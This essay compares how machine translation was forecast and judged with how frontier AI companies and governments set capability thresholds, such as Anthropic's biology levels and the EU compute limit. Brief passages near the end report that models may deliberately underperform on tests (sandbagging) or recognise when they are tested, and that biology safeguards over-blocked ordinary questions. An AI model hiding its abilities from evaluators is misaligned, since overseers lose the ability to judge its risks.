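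The leading models look much better at translating small languages than they did a few years ago. In *Hy-MT3*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95 out of 100 on translation between English and 64 less widely supported languages, the same as it scored for more common ones. Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model that can run on cheap hardware, scored 88 for the more common languages and 68 for the less supported ones. But the test sentences have been public since 2022, so they may have been in the models' training data, and the graders were again language models.

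Those graders may not be proficient enough in the languages. In Ladin, a minority language of northern Italy, Kim and colleagues' automatic judge ranked the human translator 15th and gave first place to an open OpenAI model that it ranked 18th on average. Human scores are also hard to compare across languages, because judges of some languages may be stricter than others. By Kanojia and colleagues' figures, the six strong systems averaged about 82 for Armenian and 69 for German, but this is little evidence that machines translate better into Armenian. Armenian, Kazakh and Belarusian were among the languages for which WMT had no human reference in 2026.

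Literature was officially the easiest category in 2025, but difficulty sampling had not been applied to it because there was too little material. The English text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, which is a poor guide to how machines would handle a demanding novel. Scores for separate passages also do not measure qualities that build up over a book.

Length is another problem. Cohere's team gave systems the same two chapters, about 9,900 words, in a single request. On a learned metric, the translation service DeepL scored 56.5 and Cohere's system 48.9, while Google Translate and several large general-purpose models scored only about 20.

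## How well did experts forecast machine translation?

Since 1954, experts have forecast when machines would translate well, or denied that they ever would. Most of these forecasts left out a date, a standard of quality, or both, so any judgment of their accuracy depends on what the reader assumes about the missing details.

### Early forecasts

Dostert's 1954 forecast set a deadline of three to five years but no standard of quality. The New York Herald Tribune added that the machine would "eventually" pick the right senses of "taxi" and "apron" when translating a Russian sentence about a woman who taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework. Hutchins cautions that these may not have been Dostert's own words. Today's systems can make such choices, but because "eventually" sets no deadline, the forecast could never have failed.

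In 1960 Bar-Hillel called fully automatic high-quality translation a dream that would not come true "in the foreseeable future". He went further in *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962), writing that machine quality "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. He also accepted there that an expert reader could often get about the same information from the best machine output as from a good human translation, though one report had estimated that doing so took four times as long.

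In 1966 ALPAC saw no predictable prospect of useful machine translation. But according to Hutchins (2014), the systems of the time already satisfied many readers who needed information quickly.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied. Each estimated when a few of 32 tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if the lab chose to.

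The main translation task required a machine to perform about as well as a human "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". It had to do this "for most types of text, and for most popular languages", including hard ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Only 42 people answered this question. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would reach this level by 2024.

In the paper's abstract, this became a prediction that AI would "outperform humans" at translating languages by 2024. The caption of the main chart described every milestone as matching or surpassing "human expert/professional performance". The question itself was about amateurs, so the same date was attached to three different standards. The trade publication Slator noticed that the question was about amateurs, but readers of the abstract alone would have missed it.

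The survey also included two harder translation tasks. One was to translate speech in a new language after learning it only from subtitled films. The other was to match a team of experts at translating a newly discovered language, using a single document written in both that language and a known one, like the Rosetta Stone.

The research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and received replies from 738 people, 17% of those it contacted (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). The blogger Scott Alexander compared the median answers from the two surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The forecast dates he gives for the 2016 survey differ slightly from those of Grace and colleagues, who fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

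| Task | Answers in 2016 | Combined forecast, 2016 | Median answer, 2016 | Median answer, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translate like a bilingual amateur | 42 | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 38 | 2026 | 2026 | 2028 |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one document | 35 | 2033 | 2036 | 2032 |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's public release. About 250 of them answered each task question. Respondents still treated amateur-level translation as a future event, with at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of 2022 (p = 0.26).

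Researchers disagreed widely in a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). Nine of them estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of "human-level translation". The median was ten years, but the answers ranged from one year to 200.

### A forecast about BLEU

The Metaculus question *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score"* (2017) had a title that ended "comparable to that of professional human translators". Forecasters on the public site had to predict when an English–French system would reach a BLEU score of 45. The question's writer believed that a score of 50 was comparable to professional work, and chose 45 as roughly halfway between that and the record at the time, 40.56. A system that scored 45 would therefore fall short of professional quality by the writer's own standard.

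The 160 forecasters' median date was January 2021, more than two years too late for the BLEU milestone, which Metaculus resolved as of 2 October 2018. By the literal meaning of the question's title, the forecast was about three years too early, because machines began to outrank professional translations regularly in the WMT contests only around 2024.

### The forecasts together

| Forecaster | Wording | Horizon | Outcome |
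| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dostert, 1954 | Machine translation "in important functional areas of several languages" | 1957 to 1959 | No such system by 1959; some scientists were regularly reading raw output from Russian by about 1965 |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | High-quality automatic translation "will not come true in the foreseeable future" | None | Held for about 60 years |
| ALPAC, 1966 | "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" | None | The Air Force adopted Systran in 1970, for readers who accepted unedited output |
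| AI researchers, 2016 | As good as a human "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation" | 50% by 2024 | Probably met by about 2024 in major languages |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2017 | English–French BLEU score of 45 | Median of January 2021 | Reached by October 2018 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Same as 2016 | 50% by 2027 | Probably met early |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Same as 2016 | At least 50% within ten years | Probably met |

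The milestone has probably been met, but the WMT results don't test it directly. WMT compares machines with professional translators, while the survey question set the bar at an untrained bilingual. A machine that ranks above a professional would presumably rank above an untrained bilingual too. But WMT covers a limited set of languages and texts, and the survey question required most types of text.

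### Three standards of success

The forecasts look very different when scored against three standards that people might reasonably have in mind:

- **Gist:** the output is useful to someone who wants to know roughly what a text contains. Machines met this for some readers of Russian science by about 1965.
- **News:** readers who know both languages prefer the output to an ordinary professional's translation of news. Machines met this in about 2024 for many of the language pairs tested.
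- **No review:** the output is reliable across languages and kinds of text without a human check. Machines have not met this.

| Forecast | Gist | News | No review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dostert: by 1959 | About six years too soon | About 65 years too soon | Wrong |
| Bar-Hillel: not foreseeable, later "never" | Does not apply, since he accepted this use | Right for 60 years, then wrong | Right so far |
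| ALPAC: no predictable prospect | Wrong when published | Right for decades | Right so far |
| 2016 survey: 2024 | Almost 60 years too late | About right | Too soon |
| 2022 survey: 2027 | Over 60 years too late | About three years too late | Undecided |
| 2023 survey: within ten years | Already met | Right | Undecided |

The 2016 forecast gave 2024 as the date, which is too late, about right or too early, depending on the column. ALPAC's forecast was wrong about gist translation and right about everything else, so its critics and defenders could both claim to have been proved right. The critics were thinking of scientists at Oak Ridge reading rough translations, and the defenders were thinking of documents fit to publish.

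The 2023 survey does well in the table partly because "within ten years" is a wide range. A 50% forecast is also hard to refute, because the forecaster has already allowed for the event happening a few years after the median date.

### Two verdicts on one forecast

Even with the wording fixed, people can disagree about whether a milestone has been met. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, a 2023 blog post, checked which of the 32 milestones AI had reached by that February. It counted the translation milestone as unmet. The author had asked three bilingual friends, two of them untrained in translation, and all three thought they could translate web pages better than AI.

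In the comments, another person grading the survey counted the milestone as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. A third person thought that AI usually beat their own translations between English and Italian but struggled with idioms. None of them had run a blind comparison. The survey's definition of "feasible" also made grading harder, because it depended on what a lab could have done if it had tried.

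The disagreement noticeably changes the experts' score. The post used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

In 2016 the median researcher gave amateur-level translation a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within seven. The post checked the forecasts at five and a half years and rounded down, so it used 10% for this milestone. The squared error is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the milestone is unmet and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it is met. The average over all 32 milestones was 0.21. Changing this milestone from unmet to met would raise the average to 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% throughout.

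### Too soon and too late

Dostert's forecast was too optimistic, while Bar-Hillel's "never" and the Metaculus forecasts of BLEU scores were too pessimistic. Alexander found a similar mix across all the milestones in the 2016 survey, with six forecasts predicting dates that were too early and six predicting dates that were too late.

On the 2022 survey, Alexander found nine milestones that AI had reached sooner than forecast and none that it had reached later. But he was grading in 2023, and every median date in the survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet have been late. The count is therefore not strong evidence that researchers had become too cautious. His better evidence is that they gave future dates for milestones that AI had already reached. For example, they expected that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, though his judges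 agreed that it had met that standard in 2019.

Alexander suspects that many people answer with a number of years that sounds suitable for a hard problem, regardless of the current year. The translation answers fit this only in part. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for amateur-level translation moved back by four years, while the date for translating the newly discovered language moved forward by four.

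A handful of forecasts cannot show whether experts are generally too optimistic or too pessimistic about machine translation. The forecasters also had different motives. Dostert wanted funding, Bar-Hillel wanted researchers to change their goal, and ALPAC was advising agencies on budgets. People remember these three forecasts partly because they were bold, so they are unlikely to be typical of what experts privately expected.

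### The "80% fallacy"

Bar-Hillel was pessimistic partly because he thought the last 20% of the translation problem would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and that a few per cent would remain "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". He used the term "80% fallacy" for the mistake of expecting the last 20% of a problem to take only a quarter as much work as the first 80%. He took the term from Bull, Africa and Teichroew, who had used it about a similar problem.

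Bar-Hillel used a Russian sentence of 20 words to show how progress can look greater than it is. If many of the words have several possible English translations, the sentence may have tens of thousands. Suppose a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four. The program has then ruled out more than 99% of the possible translations, leaving only 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Yet a fifth of the words are still undecided, and they are the hardest ones. He estimated that the methods of 1960 would leave at least five or six words unsettled in an average sentence from a scientific article.

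The history of translation systems built on hand-written rules mostly supports him. The Montreal group behind Météo succeeded with weather bulletins but could not repeat that success with aircraft manuals, and Eurotra never got a general system working.

Researchers built statistical systems with a new method instead of extending the earlier hand-written rules. The new method was not clearly better at first, as DARPA's 1993 comparison of Candide with Systran showed. But researchers could improve a statistical system with more text and computing power, without working out a rule for each difficult case. Neural networks then replaced the statistical systems in much the same way.

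The 80% fallacy is a poor basis for forecasting when a field will reach its goal, because a new method can take a very different amount of effort, though it is a good warning about how hard it is to push one method further. Bar-Hillel may have been right about the total effort. Developers have spent far more on training language models than the $20 million that ALPAC counted for the first decade of research, though most of the spending on language models was not for translation. But he was wrong that no amount of effort would let a machine handle a case like the box in the pen.

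The warning also applies to the newer methods. Strong systems still make major errors on the harder WMT texts, and nobody knows whether a modest increase in data and computing will remove those errors or whether another change of method will be needed.

In 1951 Bar-Hillel had himself considered a different method, a "learning" organ. By 1962 he thought speculation about using learning machines for translation was "premature" at best and reckless fantasy at worst. He was right that it was premature, since IBM's statistical system came almost three decades later.

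## Do today's thresholds and red lines for frontier AI share these faults?

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading AI companies committed to publishing the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. Twelve have published frameworks for managing such risks. Under most of them, a developer should have specified protections in place if a model reaches a specified capability. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months.

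### The companies' thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), a model's capability is "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws. A higher level, "Critical", covers models that can attack many well-defended systems without human help. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has a single level, for a model that provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much more people can accomplish with a model's help.

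These thresholds sound alike but require different evidence. OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add to a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks a year, the chance that each succeeds, and the damage from each success. If criminals make 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage, the yearly harm is $20 million. A model that doubled the success rate would add $20 million. If the developer restricted access so that only a twentieth of this effect remained, the same model would add $1 million, although its capability had not changed. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

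Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one for the automation of research, but none for cyberattacks. The lower weapons threshold, CB-1, applies to models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new types of weapon.

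In February 2026, Anthropic changed what it commits to do when a model crosses one of these thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against CB-1 misuse, but it does not promise to meet all its industry recommendations on its own. It promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its competitors with such models have strong protections.

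Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because governments had moved slowly and some of the protections it had envisaged might be impossible for one company to provide. It also argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but the change weakens the link between a capability level and the response to it, so Anthropic's higher levels are now closer to milestones with plans attached than to true thresholds.

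### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, including testing the model and managing its risks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

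By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to train a model is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 4.2 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^12), or just over 10^25 operations. A developer can therefore tell before training whether a model is likely to cross the line, which isn't possible with any of the companies' capability thresholds.

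California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures define the harm that a framework must address, but they don't limit how capable a model may be, and companies still write their own thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what would count as a violation is legally unclear. A promise to act at 75% on a named test is easier to enforce than a promise to act on "severe" risk, because a court can check whether the model reached that score.

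### Red lines on use, behaviour and capability

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. It left the exact lines to governments but suggested several examples, which would require checking different things.

The ban on AI control of nuclear launches is a red line on use, so inspectors would check who or what can give the order. A ban on systems that pass themselves off as human is a red line on behaviour. Investigators can look for violations by talking to the systems, though finding none in 10,000 conversations does not prove that there will be none in the next million. A ban on developing systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation is a red line on capability. Whoever designs the test has to decide how much human help a system can receive, and how many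 times it can fail, and still count as able to replicate itself.

Only the last kind fully shares the difficulties of capability thresholds, and mistakes with it are also the hardest to correct. A government can stop a forbidden use after discovering it, but nobody can reliably recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work.

Some dangers can have more than one kind of line. International law already forbids biological weapons, whether or not their makers use AI. A limit on a model's capability is meant to keep people who would ignore that law from getting useful help.

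### Acting on a capability nobody had confirmed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its tests had included whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, experts' attempts to get dangerous help from it, and questions about virology. According to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help its policy was meant to guard against, but had not established that it did.

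In a news report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, described the concern that a novice might try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and said the company's modelling suggested "that this might be possible". The new safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model and programs called classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

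Other developers made similar decisions that year. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models could give novices meaningful help.

A weak test helped Microsoft claim human parity under its 2018 definition, but under the rule Anthropic applied in 2025, the company would have to keep its safeguards if a test were too weak to rule out the danger.

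### The 2026 biology judgements

CB-2 shows most clearly how a threshold leads to a decision. It applies to a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic's policy explains this with an imagined team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model crosses the threshold if it lets the team do what would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available.

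Anthropic used several kinds of evidence to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.1 met this definition. The model's *System Card* describes experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with it, then rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. No expert gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields.

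Another exercise gave five teams 16 hours to do a harmless task, designing a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using language models, and two of the five biologists specialised in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the others', and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The company that ran the exercise concluded that the model had largely closed the expertise gap for this task, and Anthropic agreed.

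Anthropic also ran automated tests, including an RNA design problem that 57 people had attempted for comparison. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, because it produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company still restricted access to some advanced biology capabilities, as it had for the previous model, so its response did not depend entirely on the threshold.

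Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, likewise treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biology safeguards it had already applied to other models.

The next decision came in November, when Anthropic again judged that its model was below CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of this model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

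The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but had less confidence in the method. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made subtle errors of judgement.

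"We need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold," Mowshowitz wrote. He expected somebody to eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and doubted that these tests would reveal it in advance. His objection is fair. The estimated time saved had almost doubled, but an outsider cannot tell whether this brought the model halfway to the threshold or hardly any closer. DARPA's translation programme at least told its contractors they needed 75% accuracy on text.

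### Which human, and whose test?

CB-2 defines its human baseline better than most claims about machine translation did. The policy specifies roughly how many specialists are on the team, what resources they have, and which older AI models to use for comparison. The 2016 survey's baseline, "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", was much looser. CB-1 is closer to the survey's level of precision, because "significantly help" leaves open how much help is significant.

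The tests match the CB-2 definition less well. The plant-disease specialists in the crop exercise were not necessarily world-leading, so the exercise could not show directly whether a model replaces such people. With only five teams, it was also too small for a comparison of rankings to show a significant advantage for the specialists at the usual 5% level. Even if the two specialist teams had ranked first and second, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. The exercise is useful evidence that non-specialists can do good work with the model, but a poor measure of the remaining gap between them and specialists.

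Vague wording is common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. The study scored written commitments, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, and it predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

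The builders also choose most of the tests, as at the 1954 demonstration. Anthropic writes its thresholds and runs most of the evaluations of its models, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on its risk assessments. But independent experts graded the crop exercise, and outside groups helped design several of the automated tests. METR (2026) also tested Opus 5.5 for its effect on AI research, under an unpaid agreement that gave it access for ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though, and METR did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

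The Georgetown team wanted its program to succeed, so it chose sentences the program could handle. A developer testing for dangerous abilities has the opposite incentive, because it benefits commercially if its model fails. Testers can easily cause such a failure by accident, for example by allowing too little time or choosing questions badly. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best one. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

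### Tests that no longer help

Quick tests of biological risk have become saturated, as WMT's easier texts did. Anthropic reported in a February 2026 post that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. It also could not conclude that the risk was high, because answering questions about viruses is much easier than making one in a laboratory.

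A laboratory trial would be closer to the real task. Anthropic supported a large one, but the results were ambiguous. The company also noted that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. ALPAC's critics had made a similar but milder complaint about the age of the committee's evidence.

The judgement therefore rests on slower and more subjective evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card* found that most of the case against CB-2 depended on the model's failures in exercises with people. Such evidence can be more informative, much as error marking by professional translators was more informative than BLEU, but it makes the result depend on which experts took part. Of three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a score of 0.

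These tests all measure proxies. An expert's rating of a written plan stands in for whether the plan would work, and work on a harmless virus stands in for work on a dangerous one. Evaluators have little alternative, because running the real test would be unsafe and unethical. But inferring the real result from a proxy still requires evidence, and Anterola and colleagues found too little of it to calculate a quantitative threshold for biological risk.

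The European limit on computing has the usual weakness of a proxy. It is easy to measure, but two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in what they can do. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from refinement after initial training and from letting models use more computing while they answer. The European total excludes computing used to answer users. The limit is better for choosing which models to examine closely than for measuring danger, and legislators seem to have seen this, since the law allows exceptions.

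### Changing the line as models approach it

Anthropic made several of its revisions around the time of decisions they affected, or while it was finding a threshold hard to apply. The first column gives the date of each change.

| Date | Change | What happened around that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 May 2025 | The stronger security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders | Anthropic brought the standard into use the same month |
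| 24 February 2026 | The strongest protections became recommendations for the industry | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had called it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an AI research threshold |
| 26 May 2026 | New wording for CB-2 | In June, Anthropic found the CB-2 judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models |
| 8 July 2026 | Narrower conditions for the AI research threshold | In November, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had wrongly judged a model to be below it |

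The CB-2 change shows why such timing matters. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier wording focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic described the change as a clarification. But the new wording looks harder to meet on this point, because a model might help such a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic then judged Mythos 5 against the new wording and found that the model did not meet it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the judgement would have been the same under the old wording.

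The July change clarified Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress. If progress normally multiplies a measure of AI development by 9 each year, doubling the rate means multiplying that measure by 81, which is two ordinary years of progress in one. The revision made clear that observed progress must speed up. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI tools, and the tools keep it steady. The model does not cross the threshold, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been without the tools.

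Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and steady progress might continue without accelerating. This is coherent, but it means that evidence of a large contribution from AI is no longer enough. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI had sped up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Under the July wording, even a firm estimate of 3 would not show that the threshold had been crossed without evidence that overall progress had accelerated.

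A company has good reason to revise a threshold it knows to be badly drawn, because keeping it would undermine the threshold's purpose. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were mostly chat programs, and it could not have known which tests would remain useful. In 2024 it stopped treating an early level of autonomous ability as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had come to believe that models at that level did not need them. It also abandoned fixed tests because it thought they might miss new risks or raise alarms too early.

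Translation researchers improved their tests in the same way. After machines appeared to beat professional translators in 2018, WMT and its critics changed the raters, the texts and the amount of context, and most of those changes made the comparison more accurate. But outsiders found many of the faults in the parity tests and could rerun the evaluation on published translations, whereas an AI developer revises a rule that constrains its own products.

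*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February rewrite, replies that the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI argued that honesty about what a company will do is better than a commitment it will not keep, but worried that competitors might weaken their own policies in response. Both points support openly changing an unrealistic promise, but they do not show that each change was an improvement.

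Anthropic publishes its revisions with reasons, so outsiders can scrutinize them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification. They also found that without a record of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

### Where the comparison with translation fails

The two possible mistakes, missing a dangerous model and raising a false alarm, differ in cost far more than the two mistakes did in translation. Suppose that safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent a $10 billion disaster if a model is dangerous. They are worth having whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 0.1%, though a 0.1% chance of being right would be far too low to justify announcing human parity in translation. On those figures, a developer should act long before it is confident that the model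 has crossed a threshold, even though most of its alarms may turn out to be false.

False alarms still make a model less useful. Fable 5's biology safeguards sometimes passed ordinary questions about health or schoolwork to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these biology-related switches by about 85%. Users lost some help in the meantime, but Anthropic could correct the mistake within months, whereas a release that enabled an epidemic would be much harder to put right.

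This asymmetry makes the choice between two rules important. For CB-1, Anthropic says it is hard to be confident about whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it applies the protections anyway. For CB-2, it concludes from the model's observed weaknesses that the model has not crossed the threshold. That conclusion may well be right, but it requires much more trust in the tests.

The tests may also understate what a model can do because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call "sandbagging". Organizers of translation contests have not had to consider whether a system was translating badly on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected until after release.

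Refusals can have a similar effect without any deception, so Anthropic ran many of its biology tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives, as one of the limitations of its sabotage risk assessment, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

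Failure on the pronoun sentences was easier to interpret than success, because a program could find the right answer by a shortcut. For dangerous capabilities, success is usually easier to interpret. A model that completes a realistic dangerous task has shown that it can, whereas one that fails may lack the ability, or may have refused, held back or been given poor instructions.

The public record is also much thinner than in translation. Developers cannot safely publish every detail of their tests for biological weapons risk. A bad translation usually does limited harm that somebody can notice and correct, but an error in setting the threshold might become visible only through a catastrophe. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Those who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people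 exposed to serious harm.

There is some evidence from real use. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported such work. The report shows that the concern is not purely hypothetical, but not how much the model would have helped if Anthropic had not intervened.

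## How should a capability threshold be set and tested?

A developer or regulator who wanted to avoid the mistakes made in translation could work through nine steps:

1. State the feared outcome.
2. Name the people who would use the system, their setting, and how much human help they would have.
3. Choose several proxies for the outcome and write down how each could mislead.
4. Fix the baseline, meaning what a specified group of people can do without AI.
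5. Have outsiders choose test inputs that the developer has not seen.
6. Set the decision rule and the margin before testing.
7. Place a warning level below the threshold.
8. Attach an action to each possible result.
9. Set dates and rules for revision.

The order matters. A margin, for example, means nothing until someone has fixed the baseline.

### The outcome and the user

ALPAC's 1966 report is a good model for stating the desired outcome, whether or not one agrees with its verdict. The committee started with what its sponsors wanted, cheaper translations from Russian, and turned that into something it could measure. It also wrote out its calculation, so critics can redo it with other figures.

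Anterola and colleagues take the same approach, starting from expected harm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot trial, also recommends deriving the definition of uplift from an explicit model of the risk.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does something similar for cyberattacks. Meta first names an outcome, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. It then gives a scenario, in which an attacker steals a company's most valuable secrets for much less than criminals charge for the job. Finally, it names the ability required, which is solving complex hacking exercises as well as a professional. Writing out these steps makes it easy to see the weakest link, which is that a model might solve the exercises and still fail on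 a real network, where defenders can react.

A capability threshold should specify who will use the output. When the Air Force adopted Systran in 1970, its readers accepted raw output that would not have been good enough to publish.

A test of dangerous capabilities needs to define "novice" with the same care. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an unreleased model helped non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It set a minimum and maximum level of education for each field. In biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a biology degree.

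Jackson and colleagues also quote a threshold from the AI company Magic. A model reaches it if a talented computer science undergraduate using the model, with three months and $1 million of computing, would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. The user, time and budget are clear, but it is unclear how large a chance counts as "substantial".

The amount of human help an AI needs can change quickly. Jackson and colleagues report that in early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. By that November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI to carry out 80–90% of its tactical operations. A threshold written only for unskilled users would not have covered the state-sponsored group.

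### Proxies

In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT placed first on the automatic scores but much lower in the human rankings, which is a good argument for using several proxies that do not share the same faults. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two such faults. A test may cover only the part of a task that AI makes easier, or its scores may rise for irrelevant reasons, such as longer or more fluent answers.

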